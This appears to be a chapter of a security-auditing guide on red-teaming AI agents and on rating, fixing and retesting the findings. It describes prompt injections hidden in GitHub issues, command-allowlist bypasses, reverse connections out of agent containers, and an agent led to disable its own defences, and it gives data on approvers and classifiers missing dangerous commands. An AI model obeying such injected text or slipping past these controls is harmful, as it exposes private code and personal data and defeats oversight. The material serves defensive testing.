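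One product helped developers repair software on GitHub, a website where programmers store code in repositories and report bugs as "issues". A developer started it by adding a special tag to an issue. It then sent the issue, all its comments and a copy of the repository to one or more agents, which looked for the faulty code and suggested a repair. A judging step chose the best suggestion and posted it as a comment. If the developer had enabled editing, other agents wrote the new code, which the developer could review before accepting.

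The testers considered two kinds of attacker. A contributor could open issues and read the code but not change it, and had to wait for an owner to tag the malicious issue. An owner could also change the code in a repository registered with the assistant, and so plant instructions or harmful programs there. Either might try to insert a flaw into someone else's software, steal private code or take over the computers that ran the assistant.

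The team had the application's code and a diagram of its infrastructure, and attacked a copy of the application in an isolated environment. The team says that this access sped up the work but that a determined attacker could have inferred similar information from outside.

The assistant compared the error messages in an issue with the code in its copy of the repository. When the two disagreed, it often treated the issue as correct. A contributor could therefore invent an error and tell the assistant to alter its copy to match. The original repository stayed the same, but the assistant based its proposed repair on the altered copy. An owner who accepted the proposal could introduce a flaw into working software.

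Attackers could also refine their wording on their own repositories before approaching a more valuable target, because the assistant was publicly available and posted detailed comments even when an attack failed.

The assistant could run terminal commands only from an approved list. The developers had left out commands they considered dangerous, banned risky options for some others, and blocked the symbols that redirect a command's input or output. These checks failed because some approved commands for editing text and finding files have little-known features that start other programs. The developers had banned one such option but allowed another that did much the same. The filter also skipped the list of banned commands after matching an approved command, so an attacker could add a banned command to a permitted one.

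The testers used these commands to open a connection from the assistant's container to a server they controlled. A container is a packaged environment meant to isolate a program from others on the same machine. This one still had access to internal resources, including cloud storage holding copies of the repositories registered with the assistant. An attacker who could only open an issue in one repository might therefore have been able to read private code from others.

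### IBM Research's test of an agent-building platform

The other product was a feature of an AI service that let customers build chatbots from a library of tools and publish them at a public address. The testers acted as an ordinary customer and looked for ways to reach parts of the provider's systems that no customer should reach. They did not count a customer's ability to build a malicious chatbot as a flaw.

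Customers could run any Python code, either by asking the chatbot or by writing a custom tool. When the testers asked the model for code that would open a connection to an outside server, its response included a warning that the code might be unsafe, but it still wrote and ran the code. The custom tools had a test page that ran the customer's code without involving the model, so even a model that always refused could not have stopped customers from running code there.

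A platform for building software has good reason to run its customers' code, so the isolation around that code matters more. The container had no limits on outgoing connections and few limits on system calls, and it could still access sensitive resources on the host machine. It also contained leftover security certificates, details of the internal system and settings with the addresses of internal services. An intruder could use these to move further into the provider's network.

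Files also survived from one container to the next, even when the testers returned later, so one customer could have read files left by another customer's chatbot. Eykholt and colleagues describe this as a risk and do not report finding any customer's files.

The staff-help assistant doesn't run code that the model writes, but its document converter opens files from strangers, and a malicious file could give an intruder a similar foothold. *Security Risks in Tool-Enabled AI Agents* uses the term "ambient authority" for credentials and permissions that are automatically available wherever an agent runs. To look for these, a tester starts inside the converter's container on the copy, searches its files and settings for passwords and keys, and tries to contact each internal service. The tester then saves a file, replaces the container and checks whether the file is still there. The auditors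 check outgoing connections by reading the live system's rules, because the copy has no internet access and would always pass a test.

### What the developers had relied on

After the tests, the IBM team asked the developers how they had expected to prevent such attacks. Each answer would have made sense for some other kind of software.

The code-repair team relied on the user's consent and considered anyone who tagged an issue to be "consenting to any and all actions performed by the agent." The repository owner applied the tag deliberately, but before the agent had chosen any actions. OWASP recommends human approval for actions with serious effects, and programmers routinely review changes before accepting them. However, the agent could run commands long before there was a finished change to review.

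The owner might not have seen the attacker's instructions. GitHub converts an issue's raw text into a formatted page, and the testers hid instructions in a link with no visible text. The owner saw a harmless bug report, while the assistant received the raw text.

The team approved the commands the assistant had used most in benchmark tests, so the list allowed normal work and excluded many other commands. Such a list can work well if every entry does only one thing, but it works badly for a general command with dozens of options, because the developers have to foresee every harmful combination. A special function that reads one file in one folder is easier to check.

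The developers also trusted the company's cloud infrastructure, which had hosted other applications and had logging and monitoring. Those applications performed fixed functions, so unusual activity usually pointed to an intruder, but an agent writes new commands in normal use. The attackers' commands also came from a trusted internal service rather than an outside address, so the monitoring did not flag them. The agents' own records were incomplete because the systems did not always log which action an agent had chosen or what it had seen before choosing it.

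The agent-building platform's developers had expected customers to add safeguards before using a chatbot for real work. Customers can reasonably take responsibility for what their chatbot says, but they can't remove the provider's leftover certificates or separate its containers.

Eykholt and colleagues recommend narrower permissions, checks on input and output, better logs, and sandboxing, which means running code in an environment that limits what it can reach. They want permissions to depend on who made the request, who owns the data and what the task is. An agent repairing one company's code would then have no access to another company's code, whatever instructions it had read.

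One team ran these tests on two systems. The paper doesn't report how many attempts the attacks took or whether the developers' repairs worked. It shows that such flaws can survive a formal review, but not how common they are in proprietary agents.

### The limits of user approval

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment on whether people notice dangerous commands. The 1,053 paid testers used the company's coding agent, which asked for permission before it ran commands. Once in each session, the researchers replaced the requested command with a clearly dangerous one, and only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

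In ordinary use, people approve 97% of these requests. This isn't necessarily careless, since most commands are probably safe. But the same users reject 39% of the plans the agent shows them before it starts work, which suggests they pay more attention when decisions are occasional and about something they can understand.

Anthropic published these results to support a change to its own product, Claude Code. On several plans, a classifier now reviews each command by default instead of the user. The classifier blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in the experiment. Participants worked in a test environment rather than on their own projects, so they had less to lose and may have been less careful than usual. Even if real users caught three times as many dangerous commands as the participants did, they would still approve more than half.

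The classifier isn't a secure boundary either. It let through 116 of the 1,053 commands, and an improved version still missed 7% of synthetic attacks in a separate trial. Anthropic recommends that people continue to review high-stakes changes to live systems.

Approval is more likely to work for the staff-help assistant if the company asks for it rarely. The email tool could send routine messages to the requesting employee without approval, and require it only when a message contains text from an HR file. The approver would then see the recipient's address, the full message and the name of the file. A test of this control should include a suspicious message after a long run of harmless ones, because an approver who would normally catch it may miss it after reviewing 50 others.

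A sandbox doesn't depend on anyone's attention. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls sandboxing safe but high-maintenance, because somebody has to configure it for each new capability. According to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026), Anthropic reports that only some of its internal agents run in sandboxes. An auditor should therefore ask which agents and tools a company's sandbox covers.

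### OpenClaw's defences

Eykholt and colleagues also examined the February 2026 code of OpenClaw, an open-source assistant that takes requests through messaging apps and can run commands on its owner's computer. They consider it a good guide to current agents because companies often copy or adapt popular open-source projects. Its developers had added lists of approved users and tools, containers for running tools, and scans of add-ons for malicious code. They also listed formal verification, a mathematical proof that software meets its specification, among the safeguards, but the repository containing the proofs was no longer available. The permission rules applied at several levels and overrode one another in complicated ways, so a user could easily write a valid rule that allowed more than intended. By default, the main session ran outside a sandbox, typically with all the rights of OpenClaw's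 owner. An attacker could therefore, in theory, use an indirect prompt injection to make OpenClaw change its own code and switch off its defences.

Independent attack tests on OpenClaw and three other agents, reported in *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026), support the concern about defaults. Each agent had at least one serious flaw. OpenClaw was vulnerable to every attack that a sandbox is meant to stop because it didn't use one by default, although a properly built sandbox could block them all. All four agents let one user extract another user's session, and attackers could make all four send unauthorised messages. A company that shares one agent among many employees should therefore test the separation between users even if the agent has a sandbox.

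### Models, plugins and libraries from outside

A deployer can restrict its own tools carefully and still install a faulty or malicious component. The auditors begin with a software bill of materials, a list of the components and versions in a product, and compare it with public records of known flaws. The list includes the programs that open documents, images and videos. When Microsoft's red team found the outdated video component mentioned earlier, the product's developers updated it and moved it to an environment without network access, which should limit the damage if someone finds another flaw in it.

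The company should lock each software library to an exact version and install updates only after checking them. This reduces the chance of automatically downloading a package like the backdoored LiteLLM one during the few hours it is available. Developers who use AI to write code also need to check that each suggested package is genuine. OWASP warns that models sometimes invent package names, and that a developer who trusts an invented name may download malware.

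Plugins and connectors need an approved list that specifies versions as well as names. The Australian guidance warns that attackers may publish malicious tools under names similar to legitimate ones, and that agents more often choose tools with persuasive descriptions. These descriptions become part of the model's input, so a supplier can influence the staff-help assistant by rewording one. The auditors save the descriptions and compare them after each update. OWASP (2025) adds that attackers can tamper with components that an agent loads while running, which a check at installation would miss.

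*Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) recommends signed files and checks on where components came from. A valid signature shows that the file came from the holder of the signing key and that nobody has altered it since. The publisher's code may still be unsafe, so a signed connector still needs narrow permissions.

The company with the staff-help assistant rents its main model and has no model file to inspect, but its document search may use a smaller model that someone downloaded from a public website. The auditors record the smaller model's source and exact version and compare the file's checksum with the publisher's. They also check the file's format, because some older formats can run code as soon as a program loads the file.

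## Rating findings and deciding what to fix first

At the end of testing, the auditors of the staff-help assistant have three findings to rank:

- **A:** An outsider's ticket makes the assistant email payroll data to an outside address. The attack worked in 4% of trials.
- **B:** An employee can make the assistant disclose its system prompt, which contains no secrets. The attack worked in 90% of trials.
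- **C:** Any signed-in employee can inject commands into the ticket database. The attack worked every time.

Sorting the findings by success rate would put C first, B second and A last. The developers would then work on hiding a harmless prompt while outsiders could still access the payroll.

### What a finding contains

A usable finding contains enough information for the person responsible to repeat the attack, judge the harm and start the repair. The auditors write up A as follows.

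| Field | Finding A |
|---|---|
| Affected boundary | An outsider's text enters the model's input, and the model's output reaches the email tool |
| Preconditions | The attacker can email the help desk; an HR officer with access to payroll files asks for a summary of the ticket |
| Reproduction rate | 12 of 300 trials, or 4% (95% interval about 2% to 7%), with the date and versions |
| Demonstrated effect | A code word from an invented payroll file arrived in an outside mailbox on the isolated copy |
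| Plausible worst effect | An outsider obtains the salaries and bank details of all 4,000 employees |
| Owner | The manager of the help-desk software, by name |
| Proposed repair | Code in the email tool rejects every address outside the company |

The finding needs separate rows for the demonstrated effect and the plausible worst effect because the tester moved only a code word. The worst effect depends on which payroll files an HR officer can open on the live system. The auditors should check those permissions and cite them, or the owner may dismiss the worst effect as speculation.

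The owner has to be someone who can change the component named in the repair. The model's provider would be a poor choice of owner for A, even though the model followed the instructions in the ticket, because the company can block outside addresses itself.

### Scoring the findings with CVSS 4.0

The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) is the usual way to rate software flaws. FIRST, a non-profit that supports security incident response teams, maintains it and published the current version in November 2023. An assessor chooses values for 11 Base metrics, which describe how an attack works and what it damages, and a calculator turns them into a score from 0 to 10. Scores from 4.0 to 6.9 are Medium, 7.0 to 8.9 are High, and 9.0 to 10 are Critical.

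The table applies the definitions in FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0* (2023) to the three findings. For simplicity, it treats the assistant and the files it can read as one system.

| Metric | A: payroll data | B: system prompt | C: database |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack Vector | Network | Network | Network |
| Attack Complexity | Low | Low | Low |
| Attack Requirements | Present, because the attack usually needs repeating | None | None |
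| Privileges Required | None | Low (employee account) | Low (employee account) |
| User Interaction | Passive (an HR officer requests a summary) | None | None |
| Loss of confidentiality | High | Low, or None | High |
| Loss of integrity | None | None | High |
| Loss of availability | None | None | High |
| Harm to other systems (three metrics) | None | None | None |
| **Base score** | **6.0, Medium** | **5.3, Medium, or 0.0** | **8.7, High** |

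C scores high on all three kinds of loss because the ticket tool's account can read, change and delete every ticket. B scores zero because the auditors choose None for confidentiality. FIRST tells analysts to rate only outcomes they are confident an attacker can achieve, and this prompt reveals nothing confidential. An assessor who counts any disclosure as a small loss of confidentiality would give B 5.3, just below A.

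A Base score describes a reasonable worst case across all the places where a product runs. The deployer can add Environmental metrics, which cover its own controls and the importance of its data, and Threat metrics, which cover known attacks. FIRST strongly recommends adding both, but many organisations may not. A manager at the security firm Qualys said in README's *CVSS 4.0 is shaking up vulnerability management. Here's what's changed* that organisations without staff to supply these values will fall back on the supplier's score. The staff-help assistant has no supplier's score because the company built it, so the auditors have to choose every value themselves.

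They should be careful with the Threat metrics, which lower a score if nobody has exploited the flaw or published a working attack. That is true of almost any flaw in an in-house assistant, but an employee who knows a little about databases could find C in an afternoon.

### Where CVSS fits badly

CVSS has no field for a success rate, and FIRST excludes the number of attempts from Attack Complexity. The closest match is Attack Requirements. An assessor marks it as Present if success depends on conditions outside the attacker's control and the attack may need several launches. FIRST reserves None for attacks that work in "all or most instances" but gives no percentage. An attack that works in 4% of trials therefore gets the same value as one that works in 0.01%.

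This choice changes the score more at some points on the scale than at others. Checkmarx, a security vendor, gives a score of 9.2 to a server flaw that an attacker can exploit only by winning a race between two processes. Without that condition, the flaw would score 9.3. For A, the same choice lowers the score from 7.1 to 6.0 and the rating from High to Medium.

The harm depends on the deployer's data, and CVSS represents this only crudely. If the company leaves the Environmental metrics blank, the calculator gives confidentiality the highest importance by default, so marking payroll data as highly sensitive doesn't raise A's score. FIRST also puts the number of customers affected, the financial loss and any legal duties outside the scope of CVSS, so the company has to consider them separately.

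Attacks of the same type can differ in severity, so the name of an attack is not enough to rate a finding. *On the Validity of Traditional Vulnerability Scoring Systems for Adversarial Attacks* (2024) rated eight prompt injection attacks using an older OWASP method, which also considers damage to reputation and privacy. It rated two as Medium, four as High and two as Critical.

A provider's model may tend to obey text in a ticket wherever companies use it, but a company whose assistant can't send data anywhere may lose nothing. A single worst-case score for the model would exaggerate the danger to that company. The auditors should rate what the flaw allows in the application they are auditing and report the model's behaviour to the provider separately.

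Providers are starting to develop their own scales. A draft from Anthropic rates jailbreaks that get a model to help with cyberattacks on five levels, from CJS-0 to CJS-4. The rating depends on how much a jailbreak adds to what attackers can do with existing tools, how many tasks it works on, how easily someone can turn it into an attack and how easily attackers can find it. In one of Anthropic's examples, a jailbreak makes a model find Log4Shell, a notorious flaw disclosed in 2021. The jailbreak would have been severe when no other tool could find the flaw, but it rates zero today because every scanner detects it. The scale could help a provider decide which jailbreaks to fix first, but it doesn't measure the risk to a particular deployer's systems, such as its payroll.

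### Microsoft's classification

Microsoft's *Updating our Vulnerability Severity Classification for AI Systems* (2023) announced a set of severity categories for reported flaws in its AI products. The published table has no version number, and Microsoft may change it at any time, so auditors who use it should save a dated copy.

Microsoft rates a prompt injection by its result. An injection is Critical if it lets an attacker steal another user's data, or act with that user's privileges, without any interaction from that user. If the user has to click something, the rating drops to Important. An injection that only changes the model's answer is a content issue, which Microsoft assesses separately. Ease of exploitation also affects the rating, but Microsoft's rating table doesn't include success rates.

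Finding A is either Critical or Important, depending on whether the HR officer's request for a summary counts as user interaction. EchoLeak supports rating it Critical, because Microsoft scored that flaw as requiring no user interaction even though an employee had to ask Copilot a question first.

B is "Not in scope" because Microsoft does not treat extracting a system prompt as a vulnerability, whatever the prompt contains. Anthropic says that disclosing Claude's system prompt is not a cybersecurity risk, and it publishes its prompts. Both companies are describing their own products, so their views don't settle whether extraction is a vulnerability for a deployer whose prompt contains a password.

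C is an ordinary database flaw, so it falls under Microsoft's separate classification for online services. The AI table is most useful for separating data theft from odd answers, but it can't rank two Critical findings against each other.

### OWASP's AIVSS

OWASP's AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS) adjusts a CVSS 4.0 score to account for what an AI agent can do. The project released version 0.8 on 19 March 2026, according to Huang's *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System* (2026), and the security vendor Spektion still described it as the current version in mid-2026.

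The assessor gives each of ten factors a value of 0, 0.5 or 1, then calculates:

AIVSS = (CVSS + (10 − CVSS) × factor sum ÷ 10 × threat multiplier) × mitigation factor

The threat multiplier is 0.97 by default and when a working attack exists. The mitigation factor is 1 for weak or missing controls, 0.83 for partial controls, and 0.67 for strong, tested controls.

The staff-help assistant might get 1 for each of four factors: acting without approval, powerful tools, control through natural language and variable behaviour. It might get 0.5 each for its use of context, gaps in its logs, memory within a session and the ability to act with different employees' rights. It doesn't work with other agents or modify itself, so it gets 0 for those two factors and the sum is 6. Without any mitigation, the score for A rises from 6.0 to 8.3, B from 5.3 to 8.0 and C from 8.7 to 9.5.

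A rating of High for B makes little sense. Even if the auditors give B a CVSS score of zero, the formula produces 5.8, because it adds points for the agent's abilities whether or not the flaw uses them. OWASP's worked examples partly avoid this problem by scoring factors irrelevant to the scenario as zero. If only natural language and variable behaviour count for B, its score is 6.2 with a CVSS score of 5.3, or 1.9 with a CVSS score of zero. B's rating can therefore be anything from Low to High.

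CVSS and AIVSS also treat variable behaviour in opposite ways. A's attack is unreliable, which lowers its CVSS score by 1.1 points, but the AIVSS factor for variable behaviour adds back about 0.4.

If the auditors use the same factor values for every finding in one assistant, AIVSS can't change the order of the findings and only pushes their scores closer together near the top of the scale. OWASP's ten examples show the same crowding. CVSS rates three of them Critical, three High, three Medium and one Low, but AIVSS rates seven Critical and three High. The examples assume weak mitigation, though, and most involve very capable agents.

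The factors are more useful for deciding what to fix. In one OWASP example, an attacker gradually changes an assistant's goal, and the score rises from 2.1 to 7.1. When most of a score comes from the agent's abilities, OWASP advises restricting those abilities rather than focusing on the technical flaw.

### Putting the three findings in order

| Finding | Success rate | CVSS Base | AIVSS 0.8 | Microsoft's AI classification |
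|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: payroll data | 4% | 6.0, Medium | 8.3, High | Critical or Important |
| B: system prompt | 90% | 0.0 or 5.3 | 1.9 to 8.0 | Not in scope |
| C: database | 100% | 8.7, High | 9.5, Critical | Covered by the rules for online services |

Expected harm is the chance of success multiplied by the damage. For a single attempt, B should rank above A only if disclosing the prompt would do more than about 4.4% as much damage as a payroll leak (0.04 ÷ 0.90). This prompt contains no secrets, so the real figure is close to zero.

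An outsider can also try repeatedly. As calculated earlier, 50 independent attempts, each with a 4% chance of success, give about an 87% chance of at least one success. Over that many attempts, B would rank above A only if it did almost as much damage as a payroll leak.

Choosing between A and C is harder. Anyone who can send an email can exploit A, and the company can't recall payroll data once it has left. C requires an employee's account but works every time, and it lets the attacker destroy records as well as read them. If tickets contain medical details, C could be worse.

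The company can act before it settles this. It can switch off email to outside addresses within an hour, which removes the worst effect of A, and then repair the database query the same day. The remaining work on A can wait until C is fixed. B needs no repair, but the auditors keep it on record so that someone rechecks it if a developer later adds a password to the prompt.

### The argument over single scores

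A single score lets a company compare findings from different testers and set deadlines, such as seven days for anything Critical and 30 days for anything High. It also leaves managers less room to argue for exceptions to avoid delaying a product. Wixey reports in *Prioritizing patching* that the payment card industry and parts of the US government require CVSS scores. He also cites research in which the median organisation could fix only about 15% of the vulnerabilities published each month, so most organisations need a quick way to sort them.

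The main objection is that a single score hides the judgements behind it. For A, two reasonable disagreements give four different CVSS scores.

| | Attack Requirements: Present | Attack Requirements: None |
|---|---|---|
| The officer's request counts as interaction | 6.0, Medium | 7.1, High |
| The officer's request doesn't count | 8.2, High | 8.7, High |

Readers of a report that gave only 6.0 would not learn that three of the four combinations are High. The score also doesn't reflect uncertainty about the success rate or about which files the officer can open. FIRST requires anyone who publishes a score to include the metric values behind it, and an internal report should include them too.

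Decimals make AIVSS scores look more precise than they are. OWASP warns that the scores rank findings but don't measure the distance between them, so the step from 5 to 6 may not equal the step from 9 to 10. Averaging the scores of several findings is therefore meaningless. OWASP advises treating scores within the same severity band as equal, so findings scored 9.4 and 9.7 would have the same priority.

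Another approach, Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC), replaces the total score with a short series of questions that lead assessors to a decision about what to do. The CVE Program recommends adding this analysis to vulnerability records where practical, and OWASP is working on a version for agents. GCVE's *Common Weakness Enumeration* shows some of the answers for a GitLab flaw published in October 2026, which let a signed-in user insert text into an AI agent's instructions and possibly run commands as somebody else. The record lists no known exploitation, an attack that can't be automated, and total technical impact. These answers show that the flaw is dangerous but not yet urgent for everyone, which a single number would not convey.

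Decision trees still depend on judgement and are harder to put in a contract. The company with the staff-help assistant could use both methods. The CVSS band would set the default deadline, and if the assessors disagreed about a metric, the higher band would apply. A written rule could override the score whenever someone outside the company can obtain personal data. The company should agree on this rule before testing starts, so that nobody can tailor it to a particular finding.

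### Accepting residual risk

After the company blocks the model from sending email to outside addresses, the model may still follow an outsider's instruction and email payroll data to the wrong employee. The company can work further on the flaw, accept the remaining risk for a time, or restrict the feature.

The person who accepts the risk should have authority over whatever the attack would harm, and should be able to pay for the repair or stop the feature. For payroll data, this is probably the HR director, after the security lead has explained the finding. The developer who built the email tool shouldn't sign off on the risk, and neither should the auditor, who would then be judging their own decision next year. The HR director's acceptance doesn't remove the company's legal duties to the employees whose salaries would leak, because they haven't agreed to the risk.

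OWASP recommends a governance board for high-risk agents, with senior people from security, law, privacy, risk and the business, and a separate committee to classify each system. That makes sense for a bank with dozens of agents. For one help-desk assistant, a signature from the HR director and a written opinion from the security lead would probably be enough.

Every acceptance needs an end date, or a temporary exception becomes permanent. Reasonable starting points are 30 days for a High finding, 90 days for a Medium one and a year for a Low one, though these are not limits from a standard. The acceptance should also lapse if the facts behind it change. OWASP calls for a new assessment when a system gains a tool, model, memory store or outside connection, or when attackers develop new techniques. An acceptance based on a 4% success rate is therefore no longer valid once the provider replaces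 the model.

A compensating control reduces the risk while the flaw remains. For misdirected payroll emails, this could be the approval step suggested earlier for messages containing text from an HR file. The signed record lists the control, the person who runs it and the date of its last test. An alert triggered after an email is sent doesn't qualify on its own, because the data has already leaked.

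The company should restrict a feature if a single successful attack would do lasting harm, an outsider or ordinary employee could easily be the attacker, and no tested control would block the attack. Before the repair, A met all three conditions. Switching off outside email caused very little disruption, because employees could still ask about leave and expenses, and the help desk could answer outsiders by hand.

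Sometimes a narrow restriction isn't possible. If the email tool and the document search shared one account, and nobody could limit either without breaking both, the company would have to suspend the whole assistant until the developers had separated them. The HR director may find it hard to justify the suspension when the attack fails 96% of the time, but the auditors can point out that the outsider can keep trying by sending more tickets.

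## Fixing, retesting and monitoring

A finding is ready to close once someone has repeated the attack on the corrected system, seen it fail for the intended reason and kept the evidence. Until then, the company with the staff-help assistant keeps A, B and C on one list.

| | A: payroll data | B: system prompt | C: database |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owner | Manager of the help-desk software | Lead developer of the assistant | Lead developer of the ticket tool |
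| Deadline | 7 days, because an outsider can obtain personal data | No repair due | 30 days, because the score is High |
| First step | Switch off email to outside addresses within an hour | Record why the company accepts it | Repair the query the same day |
| Lasting repair | The email tool's code rejects outside addresses | None while the prompt contains no secrets | Every field uses parameters, and the database account can only add tickets |
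| Retest | Call the email tool directly, then resend the ticket | Search the prompt for passwords and keys at every release | Call the ticket tool directly, then attack through the mailbox |
| Evidence | Blocked calls in the tool log; an empty outside mailbox | Signed acceptance; search results | Stored test titles; the account's list of rights |
| Status | Outside email closed; misdirected email open | Accepted for a year | Closed |

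After blocking outside addresses, the owner splits finding A into two entries, because closing it as a whole would drop the remaining risk of misdirected email from the list. The new entry records that risk, the HR director's signed acceptance of it, and the date the acceptance ends.

Someone other than the developer who wrote a fix should close the finding. That person should also check which version the live system is running, because a fix can pass every test on a test copy and never reach production.

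### What each repair guarantees

The company had several ways to repair A. The table puts them in order, starting with the one that guarantees most.

| Repair | Version for finding A | What it guarantees | How it can still fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove a permission or data path | Take outside email away from the assistant | The model can't use a route that doesn't exist | Data leaves by another route, or someone restores the permission |
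| Enforce a rule in code | Reject any recipient outside the company | The same result however the attacker words the ticket | The rule has a bug or misses a case |
| Ask a person | The HR officer approves each outside email | Somebody has a chance to notice | People approve out of habit |
| Filter input or output | Block tickets that look like attacks and emails that look like payroll data | Nothing, though fewer known attacks succeed | The attacker rewords the ticket or encodes the data |
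| Change the system prompt | Tell the model to ignore instructions in tickets | Nothing, though the model may obey less often | The model follows the ticket anyway |

Stronger repairs usually take something away from users, so the right choice depends on what the system can damage. In one of Cobalt's 2025 case studies, an AI tutor discussed human reproduction, and Cobalt recommended stricter input validation, output filters and a better system prompt. These are weak repairs, but the harm was the text itself, so there was no permission to remove. In another, a fraud detection system leaked personal data, and the repair included restricting the model to the data fields it needed. A filter alone would have left the other fields accessible to later attackers.

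Filters often look better in a product test than they are. Researchers have repeatedly tested published defences that had stopped nearly all of a fixed set of attacks, and broken most of those defences by writing new attacks for each one. The CAISI tests described earlier followed the same pattern. A cheap filter is still worth having because it stops careless attackers and warns the company, but the company shouldn't close a finding about payroll data because of it.

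Human confirmation belongs above filters only if requests are rare, since the testers in Anthropic's experiment approved most of the dangerous commands.

Code can check more than the recipient. Eykholt and colleagues recommend comparing every tool call with a fixed schema and a policy before it runs. For the ticket tool, the schema might allow a title of up to 200 characters and a category from a list, and the policy might let employees open tickets only in their own names. A title can still contain false information, but it can't become a command or a request on behalf of the finance director.

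### Designs that limit what untrusted text can trigger

These repairs deal with one tool at a time. A more thorough approach is to design the agent so that text from a stranger can't trigger any consequential action, even if the model treats the text as true. In 2025, researchers from several companies and universities published six design patterns that apply this principle.

| Pattern | How it could work in the staff-help assistant | What the company gives up |
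|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model turns a request into one of a few fixed actions and never reads the result | Summaries and free-form answers |
| Plan then execute | The model lists its tool calls before it opens the ticket | Any step that depends on what the ticket says |
| Map-reduce | A separate model call reads each ticket and may return only a category from a fixed list | Details that don't fit the list |
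| Dual model | One model has tools but never reads tickets; another reads tickets but has no tools | The first model's ability to reason about the ticket's content |
| Code then execute | The model writes a short program that sets out every step and data flow in advance | Simplicity, and some open-ended tasks |
| Context minimisation | The application discards the employee's wording once it has become a database query | Some follow-up questions |

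The patterns can be combined, and an ordinary development team could implement most of them. The paper that presents them includes case studies but doesn't measure how many tasks each pattern makes impossible.

CaMeL, a design from researchers at Google, Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich, does come with measurements. It develops the dual-model idea, which Willison had proposed in 2023. Suppose the HR officer asks the assistant to summarise ticket 4127 and email the summary to her colleague Priya. A planning model that sees only this request writes a program:

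```python
ticket = read_ticket(4127)
summary = reader_model("Summarise this ticket", ticket)
send_email(to=staff_address("Priya"), body=summary)
```

A special interpreter runs the program. The reader model gets the ticket but has no tools, so an instruction in the ticket can't add a fourth line. The interpreter also records where each value came from and who may see it. Before it sends the email, it applies a policy written in ordinary code. Priya's name came from the officer and her address from the staff directory, so the policy allows the email. If the address had come from the ticket, the policy could block the email or ask the officer to confirm it.

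The outsider can still influence the content of the summary. If the ticket claims that the company has a new address for changing bank details, the reader model may repeat the claim and Priya may believe it. CaMeL would therefore help much more with the second test objective (data sent outside) than with the third (false instructions to employees). Somebody also has to write and maintain the policies, and if a strict policy keeps asking for confirmation, people go back to approving out of habit.

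CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks in AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office, banking, travel and messaging work, with its security guarantees in place. An undefended agent completed 84%, and CaMeL typically used nearly three times as many tokens. An earlier version of CaMeL completed 67%. Seven percentage points is a small loss to accept for security in an agent that handles payroll, but the tested models are now old, and the loss could be larger or smaller with current ones. The average is also a poor guide for any one company, because the lost tasks may be the ones its employees need.

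The staff-help assistant has only a few functions and probably doesn't need the whole design. The developers can summarise outsiders' tickets in a separate model call that has no tools and no access to HR files. This would also remove most of the remaining risk from A, since a ticket could no longer make the model fetch payroll data for anyone. To check what the change breaks, they run 100 ordinary requests from the logs, with names removed, before and after it. If four requests no longer finish and the help desk can handle those by hand, the change causes little disruption.

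### Retesting the repairs

For A, the tester begins with the new rule and leaves the model out of it. The tester calls the email tool on the isolated copy with:

- an ordinary outside address;
- an outside address that contains the company's name;
- one inside and one outside recipient;
- an outside address in the copy and blind-copy fields;
- an internal mailing list with an outside member;
- an internal mailbox that forwards its messages to an outside address.

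The last two could get past a rule that checks only the recipient's address. If they do, the mail server needs a rule as well.

Next, the tester resends the original ticket 300 times. An empty outside mailbox is weak evidence that the repair works, because zero successes in 300 trials could still occur with a true success rate of nearly 1%. Blocked calls in the tool log are stronger evidence. If the log contains 11 attempts to email the code word and the rule blocked them all, the repair worked each time the attack reached it. Without any such attempts, the resends didn't test the rule, and the tester has only the direct calls as evidence.

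The tester also checks that the system still does its useful work. The HR officer should still be able to email an employee, and an outsider who opens a ticket should still receive the fixed acknowledgement. A developer under pressure will be tempted to switch off a repair that breaks these tasks.

The retest for C repeats the printer ticket and the crafted title, first through the ticket tool and then through the mailbox. The tester tries to read, change and delete an invented ticket using the tool's database account. All three attempts should fail even without the repaired query, because the account no longer has those rights.

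### How many AI findings get repaired

Many companies never fix the problems an audit finds. For two years in a row, Cobalt's penetration testing customers have resolved a smaller share of serious findings (rated high or critical) from AI tests than from any other type of test.

| | 2025 report | 2026 report |
|---|---|---|
| Serious AI findings resolved | 21% | 38.4% |
| Comparison | 69% across all test types | 77.3% for APIs |
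| Time to resolve serious AI findings | 19 days | 36 days |
| Comparison | 37 days across all test types | 39 days for the median organisation |

APIs are interfaces that programs use to exchange data. The 69% figure comes from a Cobalt press release, and the 37-day figure from Cobalt's *State of Pentesting Report 2025* (2025). The 39-day figure comes from Cobalt's *Top 15 Statistics from the 2026 State of Pentesting Report* (2026). It is only a rough comparison because it describes organisations rather than individual findings.

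Cobalt also writes that two serious AI findings remain open for every one that a customer resolves, but its own data (61.6% open, 38.4% resolved) give a ratio of about 1.6 to one. The two-to-one ratio fits the comparison between APIs and AI applications.

The times cover only resolved findings, so a company that repaired one flaw in two days and ignored nine others would have an average of two days. It is also unclear which kind of average Cobalt used, because the 2025 report calls the 19 days a mean, while the 2026 article calls both the 19 and the 36 days medians. The difference matters because a few slow repairs can raise a mean considerably. If nine repairs take 19 days each and a tenth takes 189, the mean is 36 days and the median is still 19.

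### Does slower repair mean harder repair?

Cobalt sees the rise from 19 to 36 days as good news. It says customers fixed only the easy flaws in 2025, then moved on to flaws that required new architecture, work with vendors or retrained models.

This is consistent with the figures. If both are means, and customers in the 2026 data resolved the easiest 21 of every 100 serious findings in an average of 19 days, as before, then the other 17.4 they resolved would have taken about 57 days on average, which is plausible for a redesign.

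But the same numbers could appear even if nobody attempted harder repairs. Imagine ten findings whose repairs take 10, 20, 30 and so on up to 100 days. After 30 days, three are resolved with a mean repair time of 20 days, and after 60 days, six are resolved with a mean of 35 days. Both the resolution rate and the mean repair time have risen, although the findings and the pace of work are the same. AI testing was still fairly new in the 2025 data, so many slow repairs may not have been finished.

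The two datasets probably also overlap, because Cyentia Institute's *State of Pentesting Report 2026* (2026) covers five years of tests and the AI tests behind the 2025 figures began in 2022. If a customer fixed a flaw from 2024 after 300 days, that would raise both the resolution rate and the average time in the 2026 report.

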